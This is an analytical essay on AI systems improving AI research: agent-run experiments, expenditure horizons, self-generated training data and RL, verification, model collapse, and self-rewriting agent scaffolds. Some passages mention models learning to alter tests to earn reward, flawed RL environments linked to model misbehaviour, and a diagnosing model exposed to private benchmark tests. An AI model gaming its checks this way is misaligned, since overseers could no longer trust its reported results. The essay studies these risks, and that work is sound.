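AI agents now run experiments themselves, so researchers can observe how far they get by thinking and testing. In March 2026 Karpathy had an agent work alone for two days on the roughly 630 lines of training code for a small language model. In this setup, which he called autoresearch, the agent repeatedly changes the code, trains a model for about five minutes, and keeps the change if the result improves. It ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the same 20 changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

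At $2 an hour for the single chip, the experiments cost roughly $100. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to scale this up, with swarms of agents tuning small models and testing the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. Critics said companies had automated such searches for years under the name AutoML. Karpathy replied that the older methods could not write arbitrary code, search the internet or learn from previous experiments.

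Autoresearch shows that an agent can find real gains with very little compute when a test takes five minutes. No human was given the same budget for comparison, so it doesn't show how good the agent was at choosing what to test. In July, METR (2026) addressed this with the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The budget includes wages and the cost of running the AI model and the experiments.

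METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. From interviews with two prolific contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record, METR calculated that a further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. That cost hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so ideas were not getting noticeably harder to find over that range. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

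METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and continuous use of 32 chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 mistook random variation in training times for progress, and none of their gains survived re-testing. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5% and an expenditure horizon of $3,300, followed by GPT-5.5, with about 1% and $2,300. Most of their gains came early in the budget. The speedrun's maintainer judged that only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's was worth adopting, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants of the program, mostly by trying different values for the same few numbers.

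The dollar figures depend heavily on how much human progress costs. If a 1% gain from human work cost $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be only $120. At $10,000, it would be $14,400. METR concludes only that autonomous agents had so far contributed little to progress on NanoGPT.

Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs. The two human contestants each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 in total on chips for all their records, and mostly worked on one chip at a time. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." So people with good ideas did better than agents that had many more chips but ordinary ideas, as one would expect if careful thought can replace much of the testing.

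A small experiment supports the same conclusion. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, carry out research projects on eight starting topics, first with A6000 chips and then with eight of the much faster H100s. The average score from an automated reviewer did not improve with the faster chips, going from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the agent was limited by its experiment design rather than by compute. The same study found that automated reviewers tend to overrate papers by agents, but that is unlikely to hide a large benefit from better hardware.

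NanoGPT results don't settle whether frontier research would stall without more computing power. A NanoGPT test takes two minutes, so ideas are bound to be scarcer than computing power. A test that predicts the behaviour of a frontier model may occupy thousands of chips for days.

### Picking the low apples

Why would an agent that outperforms a person for the first $1,000 fall behind later? Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks cheaply but can reach only the low branches, and a person picks slowly but can reach them all. If h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

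apples remaining = h × e^(−aA − bP) + (1 − h) × e^(−bP)

A and P are the amounts spent on the agent and the person, and a and b are the rates at which each finds apples. The agent's spending appears only in the first term because it has no effect on the high branches.

Suppose half the apples are low and the agent finds them ten times as fast per dollar as the person does. With spending in thousands of dollars, let a be 1 and b be 0.1.

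| Spending | Apples picked by the agent alone | Apples picked by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 32% | 10% |
| $3,000 | 48% | 26% |
| $5,000 | 49.7% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 50.0% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about $6,900. At that level of spending, the agent and the person would each have found half of the available improvements. The model also explains why running the agent twice does not double the gain, since the second $5,000 adds 0.3 percentage points. It makes sense to spend on the agent until its returns fall to the person's, and then to switch to paying the person.

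On this model, each new generation of agents brings a jump in progress and then a plateau, after which progress returns to the human rate until a better agent arrives. METR (2026) examined the speedrun earlier, in April, and its findings loosely fit this model. Of 77 records, four were credited to an AI agent alongside a person, and none of the four relied on a deep idea by METR's scale. But recent human records were often shallow too, so these four cases are weak evidence. One of the agents also found a setting that the compiled code had been ignoring for months, which no human contestant had noticed.

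Recursive self-improvement could still start with easy improvements. If some of them help the next agent find harder ones, and each generation gains more ability than the one before, the process accelerates without people. Whether it does depends on how many improvements remain at each level of difficulty.

Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. If their account of the plateau is right, METR's agents stopped making progress because they had run out of ideas within their reach, and more chips would not have helped. The agents' results are therefore a poor guide to researchers without that limit, who might instead be held back by a lack of chips.

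### Experiments that could settle the question

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill say they think we have learned most of what we can from theory and company records. They propose giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves its algorithms. They also want to test whether methods found in small training runs work in large ones, and how much software progress comes from better data. Only a company that can afford a frontier training run can check whether a method works at frontier scale, so these experiments would still leave that question open. One reader of the post doubted the approach and would rather study what stops AI from doing each task in AI research.

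Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial that varies human researchers' compute budgets. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned such trials, but in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still listed the results among the data they would like companies to provide. They describe the trial as expensive and suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. Companies could also ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

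The survey would be easy to run, but its results would be hard to interpret because no manager can guess precisely enough to distinguish between values of σ. In the example with equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1, and by 46% if it is 2. The differences are much larger with a hundred times as many researchers, which multiplies effort by 2, 10 and 30 respectively, but only AI labour makes an increase of that size affordable.

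Tools for such a trial now exist. *RSIGym* (2026) gives a research agent a budget that covers generating data, training models and evaluating them, and lets the experimenter change that budget while keeping everything else the same. *AIRA_2* (2026) fitted a curve to an agent's performance at different budgets. The best number of subagents in its formula grows with the square root of the budget, so doubling the chip-hours calls for about 1.4 times as many. But its budget is the number of subagents multiplied by their running time, so compute for thinking and compute for experiments grow together, and the curve can't show whether one could replace the other.

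A trial that measured σ would have to vary the number of agents and the computing power for experiments separately. For example, it could give one agent and a hundred agents the same total chip-hours, then repeat both runs with ten times as many. Without the repeat, a poor result from the hundred agents would be ambiguous, because they might have lacked chips or might all have been pursuing the same easy ideas.

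## Improvement through data and reinforcement learning

A company that receives no more chips can still change what its models learn from. Models can help with this work, which gives each one some influence over its successor.

The simplest way to improve training data is to filter it. Much of the web is poor training data, so developers train a small classifier to predict which pages will improve a model and discard the rest. Models also write synthetic data, such as exercises and worked solutions, and grade answers so that only good ones enter the next training set. They can also help program RL environments. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) describes environments that are near-exact copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon, where an agent can practise booking and buying.

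In 2025, people still did much of this work. Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, describes billions of dollars spent on doctors, people with PhDs and other experts who write questions and model answers. A model that could write this material equally well would remove a human bottleneck in building its successor. The successor would not need more parameters, but its developer would need chips to generate and test the material.

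### One turn of the loop

Consider a system that trains on programming puzzles of its own making. One round might go like this:

1. The model writes a short program and an input, and asks what the program will output.
2. A computer runs the program. If it crashes or never finishes, the system discards the puzzle. Otherwise the output becomes the answer key.
3. The model makes eight attempts to work out the output by reasoning alone.
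4. A script compares each attempt with the key and scores it 1 or 0.
5. The training program adjusts the weights so that the reasoning in correct attempts becomes more likely and the reasoning in wrong ones less likely.
6. The updated model writes the next batch of puzzles, with a reward for those it solves only some of the time.

Running the program gives the correct answer, so the model can generate problems that it cannot yet solve. Similarly, it is easy to multiply two large primes with a calculator but hard to recover them from the product.

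The reward in step 6 favours puzzles of middling difficulty because of how step 5 works. Suppose that each attempt counts in the update by its own score minus the average score of all eight:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Weight of each correct attempt | Weight of each wrong attempt | Sum of weights, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 1.75 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
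| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A problem that the model always solves or never solves uses compute without teaching it anything. Any fixed set of problems therefore eventually stops being useful as the model improves, and people or software must supply harder ones.

### Models that set their own exercises

Several research groups have built systems that do this with no human-written tasks. Chen and colleagues describe Absolute Zero and R-Zero as systems that develop two roles from a single base model. A challenger learns to pose problems at the edge of a solver's ability, and the solver learns to answer them. Agent0 extends this method from reasoning problems to agents that use tools. The method works well when a program can check the answers, and other groups have applied it to theorem proving and to writing hard mathematics problems.

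The gains tend to stop when the challenger settles on a narrow range of problems that reliably earn its reward, which leaves the solver with little new to learn. One study in the survey found that such systems normally collapse unless they have both a control on which examples enter the training set and a reward tied to reality.

In Self-Verified Distillation, another method in the survey, a model writes several solutions to each of a set of questions that have no answer key. It judges the solutions itself, without a program to check them, and trains on those that pass. The model improved at mathematics, science and coding. In an even simpler experiment, a model got better at writing code just by training on unchecked samples of its own output. Nobody has established where such gains stop.

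Even an accurate check does not guarantee steady progress. Lin trained models on programming tasks with a pass-or-fail reward. Within a single run, the share of tasks they solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. Standard methods for keeping the weights close to their earlier values did not prevent the collapse.

In all these systems, people chose the type of task and the reward rule, and the model supplies exercises within that design. For the process to be recursive in the stronger senses, the better solver would also have to improve its successor's training, for example by inventing kinds of exercise that the designers had not thought of.

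### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

Epoch AI calls the term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer because estimates of it include gains from better data. Millidge argues that data accounts for a large fraction of the progress. On this view, forecasters should treat compute, algorithms and data as three separate inputs.

Millidge's main example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. Their architecture and training setup are practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far better. Qwen3 trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble the tasks people care about and test. Llama 2 trained mostly on random web pages, and probably contains more information about obscure material such as old forum posts.

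The comparison does not isolate data quality, because Qwen3's training set was also larger, and training a model of a given size on more text takes more compute. Millidge admits that the essay rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence, and proposes a cleaner test that would train old and new recipes on old and new data with compute held fixed.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, used one public training recipe and one public text dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and combined them in training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. It tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Switching from 2019 data to 2025 data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

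This is good support for Millidge at small scale, but the gains from data and recipes are harder to separate than they look. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, not much more than the gain from data alone. Also, "better data" partly means data that suits the test. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 web pages on these benchmarks, probably because the benchmarks test knowledge of ordinary English web prose.

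The opposing view is that better algorithms get more out of the same data. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, contestants greatly reduced training time on a fixed stream of text, though part of the gain came from using the chips more fully. An algorithm that learned as much from half the text would be as useful as having twice as much text, and more useful to a company that had run out of good text.

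Algorithms may also matter more in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues took 2 × 10²³ FLOP as the 2025 frontier, tens of thousands of times the compute used in the experiment on Patel's site. They estimated that the improvements they tested whose benefit does not depend on scale made up less than a tenth of the total gain at that frontier, so a small experiment would miss most of what better designs contribute. Much of the work on model design has gone into making large runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory limits. Large models may also need less careful filtering, since they have capacity to spare for mediocre text. The ratio of 12 to 3.7 could therefore be much smaller at the frontier, or even reversed.

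For a company with a fixed number of chips, how much improvement remains matters more than where past gains came from. Most of the text collections in the experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and choosing better pages from the same archive can't keep producing gains forever. Synthetic data could extend the supply, but the experiment did not test it. According to the same post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that automated researchers could make much of this kind of progress by changing the data, training a model, and seeing whether it improves. That would speed up the search for better data, though every trial would use chips. Millidge expected the easy gains from data to slow down and saw signs in 2025 that algorithms were starting to contribute more.

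### Gains that pretraining loss misses

Both sides of that dispute are mainly about pretraining. Training after pretraining has produced large gains of its own, which Kaplan's comparison of loss with capability makes visible. 机器之心 gives the figures, with capability measured on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
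| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Losses are comparable only between models from the same company. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. At the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year, a 22-point gain would take more than a year and a half.

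The pattern continued in 2026. An internal Anthropic model from August had a loss of 0.238 and a score of 175.8. Claude Opus 5.5, released the next month, predicted text slightly worse, with a loss of 0.243, but scored 177.4.

Companies have also kept improving their base models, however. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Anthropic's fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026, which scored 186.3. Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), says that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. The earlier models show that RL can add a great deal to a base of roughly constant quality, but not how long a company could keep making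 such gains without a better base.

RL also uses compute. Take a model with 100 billion parameters that needed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining. Suppose that in RL it makes 16 attempts at each of a million tasks and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, or 320 billion tokens in all. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six more. The total is roughly 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4% of the pretraining compute. With 25 times as many attempts, RL would cost more than pretraining did. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out the machines that run the environments.)

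Reasoning models also use more compute for every answer, so part of the rise from GPT-4o to o3 comes from inference. The comparison shows progress without a larger base model, but that progress still depended on chips. A company with a fixed number of chips could get some of these gains by moving chips from pretraining to RL, but this would leave fewer for pretraining.

### The need for a trustworthy check

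A training loop can only reward what its check measures. If a model is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests, it may learn to write good programs or to alter the tests. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents in which models misbehaved.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank the available checks by reliability. Proof checkers rank highest because they do not accept false proofs. Running code against tests is nearly as reliable, although a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Models trained to judge quality come next, and a model's confidence in its own answer comes last. The strongest cases of self-improvement in the survey tend to have the most reliable checks, which is why they cluster in mathematics and code. Chen and colleagues describe this as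 a pattern they noticed, not a measured law.

When a model judges itself and its reward rises with its confidence, training also reinforces the mistakes it is surest of. In an experiment called Mirror Loop, models from three companies revised their own answers ten times without outside feedback. The amount that changed in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. When they received one outside check at the third round, their revisions began to change more again. The experiment tested revision rather than training, so it is only indirect evidence about loops that change a model's weights.

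The need for checkable results may matter less for RSI, because much of the work of improving AI is itself code and mathematics. Software can measure whether a program runs faster or a training method reaches a lower loss. A loop that worked only in those fields could still do a lot for AI research, even if it did little for literary criticism. Developers are also trying to make more kinds of work checkable. Some split a vague judgement of quality into many yes-or-no questions, and others train the judge along with the model. It is unclear whether a judge that trains itself removes the need for a reliable check or only shifts that need to the judge.

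The choice of research direction is harder to automate. SoundnessBench tested twelve frontier models on 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already rated for soundness, and found that the models were consistently too optimistic. This weakness is at least measurable, and training might reduce it. Chen and colleagues point out that no check of this kind can show when a question is no longer worth asking, because the check takes the question as given. Salvaggio's worry about judgement is strongest here. People could keep choosing the questions while the loop did the rest, but they might remain a bottleneck.

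### Training on a model's own output

Models trained on unfiltered text from earlier models can get worse with each generation. In a *Nature* study, Shumailov and colleagues found that rare kinds of content disappear first and the output then degenerates, a process known as model collapse.

A simplified example shows how models trained on other models' output can lose rare subjects. Suppose that 1% of human documents concern some rare subject, and each model trains on 100 documents written by the model before it. The chance that none of the 100 concerns the subject is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model and its successors have nothing to learn the subject from. If it doesn't, the subject can still be lost in the next generation. Real training sets are much larger, which slows the loss, but they also contain far rarer subjects.

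In the example, the subject can return if developers keep adding human documents. Developers can train on both human text and model output, and the existing human text remains available after they start using synthetic data. Chen and colleagues conclude that loops with no outside input degrade, as the theory predicts, but that practical systems need not run without it. It is still unknown how little outside input is enough.

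Automatic checks are another source of outside input. The result of running a program depends on what the program does, not on what the model predicted, so a training set of verified solutions contains information that the model did not have. But checking for correctness does not ensure variety, and a loop could keep a thousand correct solutions to nearly the same problem. The narrowing of challengers is a failure of this kind, and a company would have to measure variety separately to notice it.

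### Whether the gains stay narrow

Even with good checks and varied tasks, a model might improve only at what it practised. Millidge raised this possibility in September 2026, in a conversation recorded in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Millidge thought that if there were still no superintelligence in 2036, the most likely technical reason would be that models had become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but were still held back by a gap between practice and reality. The 2025 essay gave a reason to take this seriously. If companies must pay experts to cover every skill by hand, their models may lack the general ability to learn that the experts have.

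Millidge nevertheless considered this outcome unlikely, because models already generalise from RL to some extent. The timing of recent progress is consistent with this view. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and RL. A gain in one narrow skill would not move the index much. But developers can build RL environments to match its benchmarks, so a rising index is weaker evidence of progress on tasks that no benchmark covers.

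Some researchers suspect that this kind of training mostly brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. One method in the survey improved a model's reasoning with no external reward at all, which its developers took to mean that the ability was already latent. If that is generally true, RL on a fixed base model should reach a limit, and further progress would need better pretraining. Better text or a better algorithm could also raise the limit, so the model would not necessarily have to be larger.

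Gains can feed back into AI research without being perfectly general, but they have to reach the skills that slow the research down. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said in the same conversation that each new model catches up with people in some areas and its weaker areas then hold the work back, especially its judgement and its ability to check itself. A model that writes far more code than a person therefore does not make that person a hundred times as productive.

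## Improvement through tools and software around an unchanged model

Better data and reinforcement learning improve a model by changing its weights, which takes a training run. A developer can also leave the weights alone and improve the scaffold, the software around the model, which includes any procedure that decides which answers to try and which to keep. A scaffold is ordinary code, so a model that programs well can rewrite its own. One round of rewriting can take hours instead of months and requires no larger model or training compute. If rewriting kept producing gains, a company would need only enough chips to run the model and test the changes.

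### From proof to testing

The idealised version of this process is older than language models. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with a routine that works on its task and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher has axioms describing the hardware, the rewards and costs, what is known about the environment, and the program's own initial code. It tries pairs of rewrites and proofs until it can prove that

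expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of leaving the program as it is

The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

To establish the inequality, the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting, because the unchanged program would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later. This requirement rules out any small gain that would block a larger one. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite that meets it globally optimal, given the axioms and the chosen measure of utility.

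In return, the machine must forgo any rewrite it cannot prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some useful rewrites may be impossible to justify this way, even with unlimited computing power. A real machine would also miss any whose proof took too long to find.

Proving that a change will improve an agent built on a language model is hopeless in practice. For example, a new tool for running tests may help a coding agent, or it may confuse a model that learned to work differently, and nobody has axioms from which to derive the outcome. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible Gödel machine remained elusive until powerful language-model agents arrived. The new systems make a change, run the changed agent on a benchmark, and check the score.

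A test gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof. An agent that can solve half of all tasks of a given type will often score 6 percentage points too high or too low on a sample of 60, so picking the best of dozens of agents partly rewards luck. The test also doesn't show how the agent would do on tasks outside the benchmark, or whether a better rewrite might have come later.

### How one agent rewrites itself

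Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built the best-known system of this kind. It began with a deliberately simple coding agent that had two tools, a command line and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. Each round went as follows:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first holds only the starting agent.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
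3. The parent makes the improvement in a copy of its own code, producing a child.
4. The software tests the child on 10 programming tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and on the harder of two benchmarks the best children get another 140.
5. Every child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

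1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where s is the agent's score and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four. An untried agent that scores only 20% gets about 0.05. Weak agents therefore still get a turn now and then, which matters because a change can lower the score at first and help later. Twice on the way to the best agent, a child did worse than its parent. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, the system made little progress.

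Over 80 rounds, the score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes let the editor show and replace parts of a file, and had the agent try a task several times and use a model to choose among the attempts. The best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent that people had designed for SWE-bench, but scored below the best closed ones.

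Only part of this gain was recursive. In a control run, the starting agent did all the rewriting, so the rewriter never improved. That run still reached 39% on SWE-bench, a gain of 19 points compared with 30 in the full run. The 11-point difference is the best estimate of what recursion added, but it is a generous one because the full run cost about $22,000 and the control about $10,000.

The full run took about two weeks. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost around $350, and about half of the 80 child agents could still edit code, so testing them would have cost about $14,000. Writing the changes cost less, so most of the money again went to experiments.

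A scaffold that works with only one model would be of little use to that model's successor, so Zhang and colleagues ran their best SWE-bench agent with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold scored 59.5%, up from 19% for the starting scaffold. With o3-mini, it scored 33%, up from 23%. On Polyglot, a scaffold evolved around o3-mini raised the scores of two Claude models by only a little more than one point each, or about three tasks out of 225. Those models already did better with the starting scaffold than o3-mini did with the evolved one, so the evolved scaffold may mainly have fixed weaknesses in o3-mini that they did not share.

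The test also has a weakness, because the diagnosing model saw the benchmark's private tests when it proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code and found no sign of memorised answers, and the transfer to other tasks supports their finding. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a later system, AIDE², that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

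### Later self-rewriting agents

SICA, a similar agent from 2025, has no separate rewriter. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how SICA's best version so far carries out the next rewrite. SICA's score on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another agent, Live-SWE-agent, which changes its tools while it is working on a task.

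However, promoting the agent with the best score may be a mistake. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* found that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The paper's system therefore chooses parents by the performance of all their descendants. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, knowing this performance exactly would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's machine. In practice, the system has to estimate it from a limited number of tests.

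*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this method of choosing parents but changed what the agent is shown before it edits itself. Earlier systems showed it one failed attempt. The new system can also show it attempts at different tasks, which helps to distinguish a recurring fault from a one-off. Alternatively, it can add an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch of the family tree. Both systems used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and had the same budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 rewrites.

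| System | Benchmark | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 93.2% |

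On Polyglot, the small model with its evolved scaffold beat the published score of GPT-5, a far larger model. The SWE-bench result is less striking because the advantage over the Huxley-Gödel Machine was three tasks out of 60. The SWE-bench run used about 770 H100-hours, or roughly $1,500 at $2 an hour, and the Polyglot run used less than half of that.

The improved scaffold also helped with models and tasks that were not used to develop it. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on SWE-bench from 45% to 75%. A scaffold evolved on Polyglot raised Qwen's score on SWE-bench Pro, which uses larger and more difficult codebases, from 16.7% to 26.7%. However, Liu and colleagues could do only a few independent runs, and they warn that public benchmarks may overlap with the models' training text.

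All of these systems rely on the fact that editing an agent is itself a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing agents. This would not hold for an agent whose job was to write poetry. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this dependence by combining the code that solves tasks and the code that makes improvements into one program that the agent can edit in full. Their system's score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's result.

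A second experiment tested whether such a system can learn to improve things in general. The researchers first ran it on two unrelated tasks, predicting which AI papers conferences would accept and designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. They then froze the improving code and gave it 50 rounds to build a grader for Olympiad mathematics. The original improving code had a median score of 0. The evolved code reached 0.63, or 0.62 when the researchers transferred it without the task-solving code. As it evolved, the improving code had added a record of past scores and a memory of what had worked.

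This is the most direct evidence so far that a scaffold can improve its own ability to improve, which Yampolskiy made the mark of true recursive self-improvement. But the starting grader scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the acquired skill may be finding and fixing that kind of fault. Earlier experience also gave a faster start, but the advantage shrank with time. When both versions could keep rewriting the code that makes their improvements for 200 rounds, the one with earlier experience reached 0.64 and the one starting afresh reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

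### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

These experiments improved agents on benchmarks, but a system at Google improved the company's means of producing AI. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a scaffold around the company's Gemini models that evolves programs instead of agents. It keeps a population of candidate programs and shows some of the better ones to a model, which proposes changes. An automatic evaluator runs and scores the changed programs, and the scores determine which programs appear in later prompts. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger model supplies fewer but better ones.

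AlphaEvolve found a way to divide up a large matrix multiplication that made one kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. It also wrote a program for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a kernel that many language models use, by up to 32.5%, and simplified a circuit in a forthcoming Google chip.

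So a model did help train its successors, partly by getting more from existing chips. (The improved circuit won't benefit anyone until a factory makes new chips.) A saving of 0.7% is worth a great deal of money at Google's scale, but the feedback loop is weak. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a 1% saving in training time equals about two days of ordinary progress.

By Amdahl's law, speeding up the same kernel further would not help much. If making it 23% faster saves 1% of training time, it took up only about a twentieth of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would save roughly 5%. For further gains, AlphaEvolve would have to find other inefficient parts, and Google's engineers had already worked hard on the important ones. AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments, which may matter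 more in the long run than the 1% saving.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported wider use but gave no new figure for Gemini's training. The system had become a regular tool in chip design. In two days it found better rules for managing a cache (a small store of data that a machine needs often), a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers while improving the model. This speedup was far larger than Google's for Gemini, perhaps because Klarna's code left more room for improvement.

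AlphaEvolve's improvement loop is only partly automatic, because people still have to decide what it should optimise for each new kind of problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator. Writing a good one is hard. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with the system, experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

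### What a better scaffold is worth in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain, a measure of how much training compute an improvement such as a scaffold could replace. A benchmark percentage alone does not show this. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the improvement, and would have needed an estimated compute C′ to reach the same score without it, the gain is C′/C.

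Most of the methods they surveyed had a gain above 5 on the relevant benchmarks, and some were above 20. One example was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On questions of fact and arithmetic it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Such methods usually cost less than 1% of the original training run, but many made the model much more expensive to use:

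| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out the reasoning step by step | More than 9 | 10 times |
| An agent that plans, acts and learns from its mistakes | More than 10 | About 80 times |
| Generating 100 solutions and choosing one with a trained checker | More than 26 | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were also narrower than those from more training, which helps with nearly everything. A calculator, for example, helps with sums. Several methods, including Toolformer and the trained checker, needed some extra training, so they are not pure examples of improving an unchanged model. The gains also do not simply multiply when a developer combines methods.

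These numbers are out of date because developers have since trained models to reason at length and use tools, so a company can't get the same gains again by adding a prompt. The newer experiments with self-rewriting agents hold the model fixed, which isolates the scaffold's effect better than the 2023 survey could, but they report benchmark scores, so the compute equivalent of their gains is unknown. The gains also depend on the starting scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with a crude one, which left plenty of easy improvements.

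For a company with a fixed stock of chips, the last column of the table is as important as the gain. The model in the earlier example has 100 billion parameters and took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and an agent that uses 80 times as much needs 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Training the same model on ten times as much text would take an extra 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The agent therefore improves answers with less additional compute than the longer training would, until it has given about 3.4 billion answers. This makes it a good use of compute for a few hard research problems but a poor one for a popular chatbot. It also reduces the number of automated researchers a company can run, because chips that could run 8,000 copies of the plain model could run only 100 copies of the agent.

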